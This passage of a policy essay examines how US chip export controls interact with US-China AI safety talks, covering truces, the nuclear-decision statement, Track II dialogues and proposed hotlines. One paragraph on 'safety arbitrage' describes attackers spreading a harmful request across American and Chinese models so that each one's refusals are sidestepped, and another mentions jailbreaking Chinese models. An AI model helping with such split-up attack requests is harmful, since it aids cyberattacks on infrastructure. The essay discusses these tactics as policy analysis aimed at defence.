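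This fits Chan's description, written after the October 2025 meeting, of China's main goal as halting the expansion of American measures. Beijing had already won some of that in the truce Trump and Xi agreed there, under which Washington suspended its Entity List expansion for a year and China paused its new rare earth rules. In the same Brookings collection, Jonathan Czin, a fellow at the China Center who once staffed meetings with Xi for the National Security Council, called this a "pernicious precedent", because export controls had previously been non-negotiable. He pointed out that China had no rare earth controls of this kind when Trump took office in January 2025, so it had received a concession for suspending a threat it had only recently created.

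Hass was less critical. He called the agreement a shallow truce, but thought both sides had reason to want one. China could use the time to become more self-sufficient, and Trump's advisers said they needed several years to end American dependence on Chinese rare earths and magnets. He thought the important question was which country would use the time better. This view of leverage differs from the argument about Taiwan, since both countries are now trying to become less vulnerable to each other's threats before they have to face them.

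At their May 2026 summit, the United States and China endorsed "constructive strategic stability" as a framework for relations. Czin called it a trap in Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026), a podcast with Hass, Chan and Kim. He thought China would use it to "box us in" on export controls and arms sales to Taiwan, and would accuse the United States of breaking the agreement whenever it added a restriction. He also expected the prospect of Xi's visit to Washington in September to discourage major American moves until then. Kim was more favourable to the framework. She thought stability was worth pursuing in itself, but said the two sides expected very different things from it.

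Czin's forecast was fairly accurate. The Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad by mid-June, but the much larger rule on remote access came only in November, after Xi's visit and the midterm elections. The Nvidia scandal had also become public by then, so the delay does not clearly prove that Beijing's diplomacy had worked.

### The case for holding firm

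Supporters of strict controls take the opposite view of leverage. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale". Scissors and Wong argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. On this view, controls in force give the US leverage, because China has to offer something to have them relaxed, and relaxing them under pressure invites more pressure.

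Some of the best evidence for this comes from the China Center. In "It pays to push back", a comment on the 2025 truce, Chan argued that the meeting had validated Beijing's strategy of retaliating forcefully. Czin wrote that American leverage had dissipated as China showed that it was consistently willing to retaliate. Hass blames the loss of leverage on the decision to impose the controls, while Czin attributes more of it to how Washington responded to China's retaliation. Both can be right, since Hass is discussing a threat Washington could have saved for a war and Czin is discussing its position in trade talks.

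The evidence is mixed on whether China will make concessions in return for relief from the controls. Beijing paused its rare earth rules in exchange for Washington suspending a new restriction, so it values a halt to further controls. But it has shown no eagerness to make concessions for the H200, which Washington offered anyway. The controls probably give Washington more leverage when they cover things China wants but cannot yet make, such as advanced chipmaking tools.

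Strict enforcement would also have uneven results. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced its rules strictly and withdrew the H200 licences, its lead in total computing power would double in 2027, from 6 times what Chinese companies can use to 12 times. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how quickly China expands its own chipmaking. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, the lead would be between 3 and 5 times by then. Strict enforcement produces a larger lead whether Chinese chipmaking grows quickly or slowly, but the advantage is small if it grows quickly, which Hass thinks controls encourage. Rhodium's estimates don't include the harm from Chinese retaliation, and it expects fear of that retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to either policy.

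The November rule is the latest test. Commerce issued it three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead. Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, and the two governments promised an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The meeting is better evidence for Sisson than the events of 2025 were, though China may be waiting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing blamed the new restrictions on divisions within the administration and saw Trump as its best option for stopping them.

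Hass, Czin and Chan of the China Center last assessed the relationship together before these events, in Brookings' *What's next for US-China relations after Xi Jinping’s state visit?* (2026), a podcast dated 2 October. Washington has since added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The two governments have until 10 January 2027 to extend their trade truce, and Beijing could make changes to the November rule one of its conditions for an extension.

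## Can the two countries cooperate on AI safety while the controls stand?

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, thirteen months after the first controls, they agreed to open official talks on AI. In Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, Hass and Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, advised the two governments on how to run the talks. They wanted officials to pick a few specific problems, because "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to a robot apocalypse. The two governments had described the talks differently. The White House said they would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety, while Xinhua mentioned only a dialogue.

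Hass and Webster named three groups of issues: military uses of AI, positive cooperation, and staying within "the realm of the possible". On military uses, they wanted common expectations about testing AI systems before armed forces deploy them, and an early agreement that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Cooperation could include standards for sharing sensitive data for purposes such as studying disease or climate risks, and compatible ways of labelling AI-generated content.

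Keeping the talks within the "realm of the possible" would mean that each side leaves out a major complaint to protect the rest of the agenda. China would not use the talks to contest the chip controls, which the Biden administration had no intention of giving up, and the United States would not use them to condemn Chinese surveillance. Hass and Webster called any attempt to settle export controls in the talks a "nonstarter". Hass opposes the controls, but he and Webster assume that the two countries can cooperate on safety while the controls last.

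### The unofficial talks

Hass had some reason to think so. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had run regular unofficial talks between experts, known as a Track II dialogue, on AI in national security. Hass and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, described the talks in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published in early 2024. Teams of security and technology specialists met quietly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They kept meeting through the pandemic, a change of American president and the October 2022 controls.

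By early 2024, the teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under human oversight and follow international law, including the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force. They had also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. These agreements did not bind either government, and Hass and Kahl were describing Brookings' own project.

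The teams also decided they needed a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, among them "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than trying to write shared ones. Suppose one government counted a weapon as autonomous only if nobody could stop it after launch, while the other counted any weapon that chose its own targets. A joint promise to limit autonomous weapons would then cover very different arsenals, and the two sides might not notice until a crisis.

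### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The official talks opened in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American technical experts outlined the greatest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about the chip controls. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

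In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also blame the mismatch between the delegations. But they say the meeting focused on military applications, while McGuire and Singer describe a broader American agenda. All three accounts are American, and McGuire was defending a policy he had worked on, so they are better evidence of how Washington saw the meeting than of what Beijing wanted from it.

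Hass and Webster had warned that the talks could become a "ritual airing of grievances", and in Geneva they largely did. But the meeting also showed a weakness in their advice, since one government cannot keep a subject off the agenda if the other has come to discuss it. The exchange they proposed was also uneven, because Washington would have given up little by leaving out surveillance, while Beijing would have had to leave out the controls, which Chinese companies and officials, by McGuire's account, considered the biggest constraint on their AI.

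Six months later, with the controls still in force, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States tightened its controls again the following month. The controls did not prevent an agreement on AI, though this was an easy one. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each country already had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to say so. McGuire calls the statement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both would give up the advantages of AI. The statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, which leaves room for AI elsewhere in nuclear forces, such as in warning systems.

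It is unclear how much the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue contributed to the statement. Its teams had reached nearly the same understanding months earlier, and Hass and Webster had publicly proposed it as an early goal. In the 2025 Brookings collection, R. David Edelman suggests that unofficial talks helped produce the statement. He says that nongovernmental participants kept discussions going when there was no formal engagement, and that quiet diplomacy then sped them up. But he does not name the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue or show that officials took the wording from it.

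### Rogue actors and Chan's proposals

Patricia Kim thinks the best reason for the two countries to cooperate is the danger from terrorists, rogue governments and lone attackers using AI. In her essay for the same Brookings collection, she compared AI to nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union eventually limited because both feared catastrophe. Washington and Beijing may come to restrain themselves in the same way, but these other actors have less to lose, and AI is much easier to obtain than enriched uranium and much harder to monitor.

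Kim wants the two countries to act in parallel against this threat, through the United Nations, direct talks and new international coalitions. Her suggested tools include export control frameworks and monitoring regimes, so under her plan some export controls could serve both countries' security.

In his May 2026 interview with Hass, Chan proposed three steps. The two countries would agree on nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, including safeguards to stop the models from helping with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. They would share limited information about attempted misuse, such as prompts, patterns of behaviour and the kinds of people involved. They would also set up an emergency hotline, so that during an AI-enabled attack each government could tell the other what it knew and avoid blaming the wrong party.

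Hass and Chan discussed these as measures that rivals could take. Chan said the measures required no broad trust, strategic alignment or compromise on national interests, because both countries are possible targets and each benefits from stopping an attack. He had sounded less confident before Congress a month earlier, when he predicted that low trust would make common safety protocols and information sharing "a difficult uphill battle".

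The hotline probably needs the least trust, because a government only has to take a warning seriously enough to check it. Sharing misuse data needs more trust, because a prompt that drew dangerous instructions from one model might work on another, so the data could help attackers as well as defenders. Singer favours exchanges on how to test models but would not let either side explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposed at a Brookings event in October starting with "selective sharing", which could first cover incidents that are already public.

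### Safety arbitrage

The guidelines are meant to prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions. Suppose a criminal group wants to disable a power company. An American model explains how the company's control software works, because engineers ask such questions every day, but it refuses to write code for an attack. The group takes the explanation to a less restrictive Chinese model, which writes the code, so each AI company sees only part of the plan. Chan told Congress that a sophisticated attacker could spread requests across American and Chinese providers to avoid detection.

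Some evidence suggests that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, a difference that could be exploited. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making bioweapons. Chan also cited US government tests that found it easier to jailbreak Chinese models, that is, to get them to ignore their safeguards.

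Common guidelines would help most with models that companies run on their own servers. Nearly all of China's leading models are open, however, so an attacker can remove the safeguards and run one privately, where the developer cannot see or report the misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that the two countries could work on together. But they warn Washington not to press China to restrict such models, because Beijing would suspect an attempt to hold back its AI industry.

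Kim's and Chan's case also depends on how much Beijing fears rogue actors. McGuire accepts that a biological attack could be catastrophic for both countries, but he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States. Singer is more hopeful. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers take these risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the officials who would have to approve an agreement do.

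### Four ways to connect chips and safety

Hass and Webster would keep export controls and AI safety talks separate. Chan does not say what the agenda should leave out, but his position is similar in practice, since he would keep selective controls and pursue safety measures alongside them. MacCarthy and Schonander go furthest, because they don't want the talks to be a negotiation at all. They propose "parallel" action, an idea from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, in which each country adopts a safety practice because it finds it useful, whatever the other does. Neither side would then have a safety concession to trade for chips. They also say that Washington should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

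Keeping AI safety and export controls separate has become harder now that the controls can apply to models as well as chips. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and it gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access so that they could repair their systems. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards, and later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 only. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that Chinese institutions could use such models for defence, but would leave access to them out of the talks because it is politically impossible in Washington. Leaving it out may keep the talks alive, but it excludes some of the most useful help the United States could give.

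In her 2025 essay for Brookings, Melanie Sisson suggested that Washington spend less effort on weakening China and more on strengthening America, which might let the two countries manage AI risks together, especially military ones. She did not ask for Chinese commitments in return, and she presented the idea as worth exploring rather than as certain to work. The United States would lose little by this shift if she is right that the controls can achieve little more, but a great deal if McGuire is right about China's shortage of compute.

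Events since then only weakly support her view. Washington approved H200 sales in December 2025, and the two governments agreed to new AI talks five months later. But MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement of Mythos the turning point, and that announcement had nothing to do with easing the controls.

McGuire wants "maximum pressure" on China. He argues that as long as China thinks it can catch up, it will refuse any limit that might stop it, and that nobody could verify such a limit. He thinks the American lead could grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four if Washington closed the gaps in its controls. In his view, Beijing would then have reason to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for modest limits on America's, and would fear that better American models would expose any cheating. In the meantime, he would keep export controls out of the talks and discuss only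 safety. He agrees with Hass on that agenda but disagrees with him about what Washington should do to China's chip supply outside the talks.

Pressure probably wouldn't work this way. A United States two years ahead would have less reason to accept limits on itself, and China might respond by spending still more on catching up. McGuire's comparison with the Cold War doesn't clearly support his argument either. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months. They agreed because the crisis had badly frightened both sides. They didn't sign a treaty limiting their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. McGuire's point about verification is stronger, but it applies to binding limits, which Chan does not propose.

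The last approach is a direct trade, in which Washington would relax the chip controls in exchange for Beijing's commitment to stronger safety measures. Singer says the United States should reject "chips for safety" now, as it did in 2024, and that a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. McGuire opposes trading chips for safety commitments because Washington would have to hope that China kept its word and did not use its improved AI against American security. China could also keep the chips after abandoning its commitments. Because China has refused to buy the H200, Washington might have to offer Blackwell chips or chipmaking tools to get much in return.

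Of the four approaches, keeping AI safety separate from the chip controls has the best record, but only for modest aims. The nuclear statement shows that while the controls stand, the two countries can agree on something they both already want. Neither pressure nor concessions on chips have yet produced a binding limit on AI.

### The dialogue since May 2026

The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi agreed at their May summit to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work on practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, which was also Kim's and Chan's main concern. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first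 such dialogue under Trump.

The AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

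This is nearly the opposite of what Hass and Webster recommended. The ministry did not mention chips, but negotiators who handle tariffs and AI in the same round can easily make progress on one depend on the other. Still, the arrangement brought senior officials with access to both presidents into the talks. Chan said in October that official talks matter because they need a "green light from the top" in Beijing.

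Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to Washington that week, the leaders also agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The channel resembles the hotline Chan proposed in May. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

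EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments' public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a warning or what should happen after one. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. China calls the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. The Brookings–Tsinghua method of comparing official definitions would be useful here, starting with "incident".

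At the Shenzhen summit, just after the rule on remote access came out, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026), while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump's position does not rule out a hotline, but it makes common guidelines, even nonbinding ones, less likely.

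Brookings scheduled an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November. A day later, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round of talks. It is unclear whether that round has taken place, and therefore whether the new chip rule has disrupted the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
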